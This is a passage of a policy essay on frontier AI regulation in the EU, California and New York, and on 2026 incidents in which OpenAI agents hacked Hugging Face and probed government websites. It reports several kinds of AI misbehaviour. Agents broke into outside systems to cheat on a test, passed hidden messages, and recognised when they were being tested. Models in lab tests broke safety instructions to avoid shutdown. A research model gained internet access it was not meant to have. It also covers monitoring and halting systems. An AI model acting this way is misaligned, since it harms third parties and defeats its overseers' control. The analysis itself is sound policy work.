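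Disclosure can give a regulator the information a developer has, but even a completely open developer may not know how dangerous its model is, and someone still has to find out. Leading models get almost perfect scores on many standard tests, so those tests no longer distinguish a very capable model from a better one. Bengio and colleagues report that models have also become more likely to recognise when someone is testing them, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

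The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, programs that plan and act with little supervision, will follow their instructions. That proves little by itself, since engineers cannot guarantee that an aircraft will never crash. But engineers can estimate crash rates from decades of flights, and nobody has such a record for agents, whose abilities change every few months. The panel also cited laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* reports that in February, Bengio and colleagues had judged that AI systems still lacked the abilities needed for people to lose control of them altogether.

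The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the first report and co-chairs the panel that wrote the second, so the two are less independent than they look. Neither recommends policies. At the launch, the panel's other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, called its findings the minimum that all the members could agree on, according to a United Nations transcript.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have applied since August 2025. Every company that puts such a model on the European market must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material.

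Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The developer must notify the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it. Developers usually know in advance because they have to plan large training runs and reserve the computing power, as the legal text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains.

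Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that a developer whose model crosses the threshold may try to rebut the presumption that it poses systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its size, training data and number of users. According to Stieffatre's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*, a panel of 60 independent experts can prompt a designation by issuing a "qualified alert", after which the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act.

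Once a model counts as a systemic risk, its developer has four main duties:

- to evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave
- to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm
- to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay"
- to protect the model and the computers it runs on from theft and attack

The Act leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the AI Office published in July 2025. Developers who sign it promise to send the office a safety report before they release a model. They must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days and a serious cybersecurity breach within 5, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. For other serious incidents they have up to 15 days. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government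 Notifications* (2025) adds that they must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the whole code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign, though it still has to comply with the Act. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* points out that the code leaves some doubt about when an incident is serious enough to report. To encourage companies to report anyway, the Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

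### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could discuss these duties with developers but could not compel them to comply. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, inspect a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal talks with developers as the office's "first tool of choice".

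The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, left these powers on schedule but postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), duties to label deepfakes and to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot began in August 2026. A ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent followed on 2 December.

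The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the office had asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine.

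In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). No fine or recall had been reported by then.

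The investigation may show that the Act has a gap. Its definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*, leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Lawyers told reporters that this puts testing outside the AI Office's authority. If they are right, a developer could have a dangerous model in its laboratory for months without having to give the office a safety evaluation.

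The Commission can argue that the Act covers models before their release. It tells developers to notify it of the most advanced models while they are still developing them, which would make little sense if the Act did not apply to those models until release. The Act's explanatory text also exempts a company's purely internal use of its own model only if that use does not affect people's rights, and a model that breaks into a stranger's computer arguably does affect them. The courts may have to settle the question.

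### California's SB 53

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a weaker law, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

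SB 53 covers frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties apply only to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, how they protect their models from theft, and who inside the company checks that staff follow the rules. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a kind the law lists, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

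Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, most of them voluntarily. SB 53 made this existing practice compulsory. The state can now sue a large developer that breaks its own framework or makes misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Developers that change a framework must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of catastrophic risks from using its models inside the company. This goes further than what European law clearly requires. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, notes that SB 53 ties its main public disclosures to a model's release but covers the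 period before release indirectly, through these assessments of internal use.

Under California's SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But the law defines these incidents narrowly. Theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if someone dies or is injured. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its own developer to evade controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

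If an AI agent broke into a hospital supplier's network and caused $10 million of damage but hurt nobody, California probably would not require a report unless the agent also deceived its developer. The European code requires a serious cybersecurity breach to be reported within five days, whether or not anyone is injured.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks from retaliation if they report a violation of the act or a substantial danger from such a risk. A large developer must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally and tell them each month how it is responding. A general California law protects other workers who report suspected lawbreaking. The EU's AI Office has a confidential tool for whistleblowers.

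Only California's attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. The UN panel put Anthropic's annualized revenue in 2026 at $47 billion, or about $1 million every 11 minutes. The European limit of 3 per cent of revenue would be about $1.4 billion. A large developer probably worries more about bad publicity, or a lawsuit that exposes internal documents, than about California's fine.

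### New York and federal pre-emption

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the act close to SB 53. The act still gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and it sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

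| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Revenue threshold for main duties | None | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Enforceable from | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
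| Highest fine | €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Power to take a model off the market | Yes | No | No |

Congress could pre-empt the American laws by passing a federal law that overrides them. AI companies complain that they may have to follow fifty sets of rules, while state legislators reply that Congress has offered no strong federal rules to replace theirs. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, however, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for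 a single national framework. In September 2026 Huxiu's commentary still treated SB 53 as being in force.

### Why training compute is a weakening guide

Whether a developer has any of these duties depends first on a calculation. A language model learns from text that software has split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, where the parameters are the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. Working out how to adjust them takes about four more. This gives a rule of thumb:

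training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This amount of computation is above the European threshold and below those of California and New York. With 10,000 H100 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training would take about 52 days. At $2 per chip per hour, it would cost about $25 million. To exceed California's threshold, the developer would have to train the same model on more than 83 trillion tokens, or use the extra computation for later rounds of training, which SB 53 also counts.

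Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token could train on the same text with 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It would be below both thresholds despite having five times as many parameters as the first model.

The thresholds also become outdated quickly. EU negotiators settled on 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023. At the rate of progress Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer could, three years later, match a model at that threshold with less than a twentieth of the computation. Developers can also "distil" a large model by training a smaller one on its answers, which passes on many of its abilities with relatively little computation. *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (LexisNexis, February 2025) warned that such techniques were undermining the threshold.

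Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, such as letting a finished model do more computation before it answers. None of this counts as training, so a model can become more useful, and perhaps more dangerous, while its official figure for training computation stays the same.

As chips get cheaper, more companies cross the European threshold with models well behind the best. Raising the threshold would exempt those companies but also more small, efficient models, so no single number can avoid both problems.

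Compute is still useful because a developer can estimate it before training starts. A regulator can test a model's abilities only once the model exists, and the model may behave differently if it recognises the test. Compute is therefore a reasonable basis for deciding which developers to question first, though it is a poor measure of which models are dangerous. The European Commission's *Recital 111* says the threshold should change as the technology does and that regulators should supplement it with measures of ability. California officials must review SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them. All three laws rely on developers to report their own totals, without the chip inspections that some researchers have proposed for treaties.

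### What officials can see, decide and stop

These laws help most with the observing part of the control loop. The AI Office receives confidential safety reports, can request more information, and can examine models directly. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a regulation in force since 10 August 2026 sets out how companies must give the office access and how it can appoint independent experts. In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, these powers are police patrols, and the complaint and whistleblower tools are fire alarms. California relies mostly on fire alarms, since SB 53 gives its Office of Emergency Services no power to test models and the office depends on what developers and their employees report. The public can read the frameworks but not the incident reports, which will appear only in an anonymised annual summary from 2027.

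Officials have to understand the disclosures they receive before they can act on them. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office has 145 staff, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign group, thinks the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. California's officials have less to decide, because SB 53 lets each developer choose its own safety standards. The attorney general can sue a company for breaking its promises, but a company can reduce that risk by promising little.

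Only the EU can order a model off the market. A recall could work well for a model that runs on its developer's servers, because the company can cut off European customers, but it would do much less about a model that people have already downloaded. The power applies to what companies offer in Europe, so it may not let the Commission halt a training run in California or stop a company from using a model internally. SB 53 would not let California do those things either. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the bill that came closest to creating an off switch, though members of Congress have since proposed one.

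The EU may also hesitate to use its powers. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law in 2026, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. By Chin and colleagues' reasoning, the power to order a recall adds nothing to the Commission's control in practice if it never dares to use it. Researchers and campaigners therefore wrote to Virkkunen before August, urging the Commission to use its new powers early because they feared that companies would draw lasting conclusions from the first few months.

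### Cost, timing and unread reports

Companies object that these rules are expensive, and the cost matters most to the smallest developers covered. Suppose compliance takes 20 specialists who each cost $500,000 a year, or $10 million in total. That is 0.04 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $25 billion, and 2 per cent for one at California's threshold of $500 million. The EU has no revenue threshold, so a start-up that spent $25 million on computation for the model in the example would have to spend another $10 million, or 40 per cent as much, on compliance. The objection is weak against SB 53 but fairly strong against the EU rules, unless the AI Office requires less of small companies or accepts that their models pose no systemic risk.

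Disclosure is one of the easier kinds of rule to correct, which helps answer those who think it is too soon for any rules. They can cite Bengio and colleagues' warning about entrenching measures that do not work, and the EU's postponement of its high-risk rules before they had taken effect. But if California asks for the wrong information, it can change the form, and companies will have wasted some staff time. A mandatory technical safeguard would be harder to reverse once companies had built their products around it. Disclosure also produces some of the evidence that critics want legislators to wait for, as it might have done with leaded petrol.

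Officials may collect reports they cannot assess, and this objection is harder to answer. The UN panel says that most governments, even in rich countries, lack the technical staff to keep up with AI. A developer could satisfy the law by filing hundreds of pages that no official has the time or skill to challenge, and the public might feel safer than it should.

One reply is that rival developers, academics and journalists can compare a company's published framework with its behaviour, and that an employee who knows a published statement is false now has somewhere to report it. Such checks are possible for SB 53's public documents, but not for the confidential reports that contain most of the sensitive detail.

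The AI Office's decision that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents were insufficient suggests that its staff read them. Regnier has also said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. But noticing that a report leaves something out is easier than judging whether the model it describes is safe. To judge safety, officials need to run their own tests, and the EU's 38 safety staff will have to choose carefully which models to examine.

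## The 2026 OpenAI agent intrusions and the White House accord

In July 2026, AI agents got out of a test inside OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and broke into another company's computers. One of the models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so the disclosures that European and Californian law require when a model is released did not cover it. By the end of September, outsiders had reported similar activity on government websites in Australia, Canada and the United States, and OpenAI was seldom the first to tell the public about these incidents.

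### Who knew what, and when

The agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the intrusion to 9–13 July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI-based monitoring software detected the intrusion, and the company reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it and that it had told the police, but the company did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that its models were behind the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

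It is unclear when OpenAI found out about the intrusion. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but did not say when. It also said that Hugging Face was already containing the intrusion when the two companies made contact. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites Reuters' unnamed sources, who said OpenAI knew nothing about the intrusion until Hugging Face announced it. Both accounts can be true only if OpenAI's staff had noticed unusual activity without connecting it to the intrusion at Hugging Face.

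There had been earlier signs of trouble. OpenAI later acknowledged in a technical report that its agents had communicated with one another in unexpected ways in May and caused an internal outage in early July. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's executives first spoke publicly about the incident on 5 August.

On 29 September the *New York Times* reported that executives had brushed aside safety warnings from some employees months before the models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The newspaper had seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing. Duball adds in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the tests then went ahead without appropriate security checks.

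The activity on government websites took much longer to come out.

| Site | When it happened | Who made it public | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9–13 July | Hugging Face | 16 July |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal | June | Australia's prime minister | 23 September |
| US Department of Education | 17 June | Transluce, a non-profit research lab | Late September |
| Library and Archives Canada | May | Transluce | 30 September |

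Officials said an OpenAI agent had reached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while doing a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had gained "unauthorized access" to "non-public files". OpenAI replied that its models "took actions we did not intend", but did not describe them.

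Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, questions whether the agent broke in, because archived copies of the portal suggest the files may have been open to any visitor. Neither side has released the agent's activity logs, which would help settle the question. By the time Martin raised these doubts, the Australian government had announced a task force and a parliamentary inquiry, and was considering whether to refer the case to the police.

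Transluce found the American and Canadian cases by searching public records of web activity, including a Portuguese web archive. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) describe failed hacking attempts against the Education Department and the Canadian archive. They also found agents using aggressive methods short of hacking on sites belonging to the White House, several federal departments, and agencies in five states. They found no sign that the agents had obtained anything not already public.

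Transluce told the Education Department about the event on 25 September, 100 days after it happened. The department then reviewed its systems and found no effect on its services, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026).

Some of the agents may not have been OpenAI's. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites*, attributes the activity at three federal agencies to OpenAI. But Transluce said it could not confidently attribute the two failed hacking attempts to OpenAI, though they resembled activity that others had traced to the company.

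On 28 July OpenAI announced that its review had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion, and only a few accounts that models had entered during other tests. The announcement did not mention the Medicare portal. Either the company had not yet found that case, or it did not think the case worth publishing.

### Agents, company and state

These events involved three failures, and each would need a different remedy. The first was that OpenAI did not control its agents. It was testing their hacking skills and had turned off some of the usual safeguards to see their full abilities. The agents went looking for the test's answers in the computers of a company that had nothing to do with the test. This is a failure of goal alignment in Chin and colleagues' sense, since a high score obtained by cheating told OpenAI little about what it wanted to measure, and the intrusion harmed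 the company.

A safer test would not have been enough, because nobody had to ask the agents to hack anything. The agents on the Education Department's website seem to have been looking for figures on school counsellors and race-related bullying, which matched a question in a standard test of research skills.

OpenAI's monitoring was the second failure. The company could see far more of what its agents were doing than anyone else could, yet Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion, and Transluce found other incidents using records that anyone could search. Transluce's researchers did have the advantage of knowing what to look for, because by September it was widely known that agents could behave this way. But OpenAI had seen its agents misbehave in May and could have started looking then.

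Governments knew very little about what was happening inside OpenAI. In June President Trump had signed an executive order directing a group led by the National Security Agency to work out how developers could give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls the resulting framework secretive. Fortune (2026) reported in August that participation was voluntary and that the White House planned to show the framework only to companies that might take part.

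Even if every company had joined, the framework would not have covered the prototype that helped break into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had no plans to release it. The Education Department also could not easily have discovered on its own that the agents had sent its website more than 200,000 requests, because a list of requests does not show who sent them or why.

Better monitoring would have let OpenAI stop the agents sooner, but it would not have required the company to tell anyone. If OpenAI had told governments promptly, they could have warned other organisations, but this would not have made the agents easier to control. Rules on reporting incidents, such as those in Europe's voluntary code, do not help if the developer has not noticed the breach.

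Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also reported that its agents had hacked into other companies' systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

### OpenAI pauses and reorganises

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI shut down the prototype and restricted access to it. It also hired the security company CrowdStrike and asked two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved. The non-profits were to publish their findings and the terms of their work, so that readers could see what OpenAI had let them examine. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks (Axios, August 2026).

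These measures did not fully work. In September a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company said it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually look for weaknesses in the containment. It has also built a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

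That is fast enough to limit what agents can do after someone gives the order. If the 17,000 events at Hugging Face were spread evenly over four days, the agents produced about three a minute, so they would have had time for only about two more. But someone has to notice a problem before giving the order. In July the agents ran for days, and a quicker switch would have saved very little of that time.

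OpenAI has also started to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs in Britain have long had to produce them. Safety cases put the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, as public health scientists wanted to do with leaded petrol in 1925. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before release. The first review covers the period that most laws and the White House's framework leave out.

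British operators must satisfy a regulator that can refuse them permission, while OpenAI judges its own safety cases. People who want to launch a product may write a persuasive case for it without being dishonest, so the value of a safety case depends on whether someone with nothing to gain from the launch can read the evidence and object.

### The dismissals

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, but the three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI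 said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The public statements do not show who is right. OpenAI has good reason to restrict some information, since details of how its agents escaped could help criminals or a rival government. A company that could not punish carelessness with such details would be less safe. But METR was one of the two groups examining the Hugging Face incident, and outside evaluators depend on insiders to tell them which questions to ask and which records exist. If employees think a frank conversation with an evaluator could get them fired, the evaluator will learn less, even if the company hands over every document it promised.

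The three researchers said they feared the company's communications about their dismissal had already discouraged open disagreement. California's whistleblower protections may not help in such a case, because an evaluator hired by the company is neither a public authority nor a manager.

Lawyers have filed a class action against OpenAI over the incident, arguing that the agents' autonomy is no defence, although Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. If the case proceeds, the court may learn more than regulators have, because a judge can order OpenAI to hand over documents that no regulator has asked for.

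### What the companies promised the White House

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", better known as the White House accord. AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) puts its length at less than 400 words. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, pitched the idea to Trump at a state dinner the week before the signing and then drafted the text. Microsoft and Amazon sent people to the meeting but did not sign.

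Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the accord's text, in which each company promises four "layers" of control. The accord contained no deadlines, but Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on some with the government in early December.

| Layer | What the company promises | Deadline agreed in December |
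|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to keep them from hacking other systems | Publish a timetable by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and fix any faults | Form the team by 31 December |
| External auditor | To have an independent body assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December, with no date for finishing an audit |
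| Board committee | To have independent directors receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes the faults | Aim to meet by 31 January |

The auditor's report goes to a committee of the company's own board, and the accord does not entitle the government, the public or the other signatories to see it. The fourth layer could still do some good, because a director who has read a damning report can no longer plead ignorance and may be liable to shareholders for ignoring it. But if the directors decide to accept a risk to outsiders, those outsiders may never learn of the decision.

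The auditor also only has to assess whether the controls work "as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. A developer that faithfully followed lax standards would pass. SB 53 has the same weakness, but it at least makes large developers publish their standards.

The accord also sets no common tests and names no level of danger at which a company must stop. It does not require a company whose agents break into someone's computers to tell the victim. It has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it.

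Avani Desai, who runs a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity, also asks in *Schellman CEO* (2026) who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited assessments of AI, so it would gain from a rule requiring auditors to be accredited, but the question is still a good one. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning $52 million from it in 2000, more than half for work other than auditing. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect accounting firms. No equivalent board inspects AI auditors, and each auditor will depend on a few very large clients for its income.

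### Arguments over self-regulation

Defenders of the accord think that legislation would be too slow. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of a House task force on AI, and that agreement in Congress was hard to reach. Companies can change a voluntary standard in weeks. Trump also argued that outsiders would struggle to inspect such complex models. Both points have some force, since officials are short of expertise and laws do go out of date. But the accord itself calls for outside auditors to inspect the models' controls, so its signatories must believe that outsiders can do this. And Congress could require an audit without deciding in advance what the auditor should look for.

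Another argument is that companies will behave well because a disaster would ruin them. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," Trump said (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He expected them to police one another. The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI delayed its plans to sell shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests that safety failures do have a commercial cost. But less than three months after the Hugging Face intrusion, it was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. Companies also can't do much to police one another without seeing into each other's laboratories, and the accord gives them no right to do so.

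Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, both signed the accord and defended it more modestly, as a start. Amodei added that people were still discussing how to address the risks (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord also says that it may make sense to turn its four steps into law. Voluntary rules have become law before, as when Cambridge made the NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA legally binding.

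Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, thinks voluntary commitments cannot work while companies are racing one another. He told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in that race would reduce the risks, because developers' unsafe decisions harm the public. The intrusions fit this argument. If the *Times*'s account is right, OpenAI rushed its testing because it wanted to move faster, and Hugging Face had to clean up the damage.

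The industry also has unusual influence over the people responsible for holding it to its commitments. Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. This does not show that the donation bought anything, and Trump had long opposed regulating AI. But it is better if whoever must decide whether to criticise OpenAI in public does not owe it anything.

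The government has since become a little more demanding. On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force, which he calls the Super Intelligence Force. Its leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the leaders then told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

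One member is building a system through which companies can warn the government of hacks and other problems. If companies use it, the system would address the government's ignorance more directly than anything in the accord. The task force discussed no new laws at its first official meeting, on 15 October. It has until mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology.

### FINRA and a standards authority for AI

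AI companies are also planning a joint body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. A permanent organisation would go further than the accord, which only commits its signatories to meet regularly to update their standards. An obvious model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates more than 3,000 American firms that trade shares and other securities for customers.

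FINRA is a private body funded by the firms it regulates. It writes rules for them, inspects their books, and can fine them or expel them from the business. Because it is not part of the government, it can pay more than the civil service. An AI authority run the same way could compete to hire people who understand frontier models.

But FINRA is only partly self-regulatory. By law, almost every firm that trades securities for the public must belong to it, so a firm that dislikes the rules cannot simply leave. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules, usually after inviting public comment. The SEC also inspects FINRA and can overturn its punishments. Most of FINRA's board members come from outside the industry. Anyone can look up a broker's disciplinary record online.

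Without an act of Congress, an AI authority would have none of this legal backing. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign even a 400-word promise, and nobody could make them join a body with the power to inspect them. A member threatened with expulsion could leave first and continue training models. No public agency would be responsible for rejecting a standard that was too weak. The companies could voluntarily adopt some of FINRA's features, such as a majority of outsiders on the board and public disciplinary records, and whether they do will be a fair test of how serious they are.

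The comparison also shows the limits of public supervision. Bernard Madoff, whose brokerage FINRA and its predecessor had examined for years, turned out in 2008 to have been running one of the largest frauds in history. FINRA said the fraud was in an investment advisory business that it had no authority to inspect. The SEC had that authority but missed the fraud despite repeated warnings. An AI authority that examined only the models companies sell would have a similar gap, and the Hugging Face intrusion would have been outside its scope.

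### Limits on what models may be able to do

An auditor can check whether a company follows its rules, but the rules may allow it to build something that nobody can control. On 30 November Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reported that the two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

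Such an agreement needs a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the token that actually comes next a probability *p*, its surprise is −log₂ *p* bits. Perplexity is then:

perplexity = 2^(average surprise per token)

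Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the correct tokens in a three-token text. The surprisals are 1, 2 and 3 bits, which average 2 bits, so the perplexity is 2² = 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

Perplexity has advantages as a yardstick. It takes little computation to measure, and developers can track it during training. It usually falls smoothly as developers use more computation, so they can predict roughly when a model will reach a limit. Unlike a compute threshold, it reflects what a model has learned, so a perplexity limit would still apply to a developer who got the same result with a more efficient method.

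On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

The first and last objections are closely related. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or carrying out a long plan without making it any better at predicting text. A company that had reached the perplexity limit could keep improving its model through reinforcement learning alone, with little change in its official perplexity figure. The July intrusions are a reason to worry about this, because the agents' ability to pursue a goal through many steps made them dangerous.

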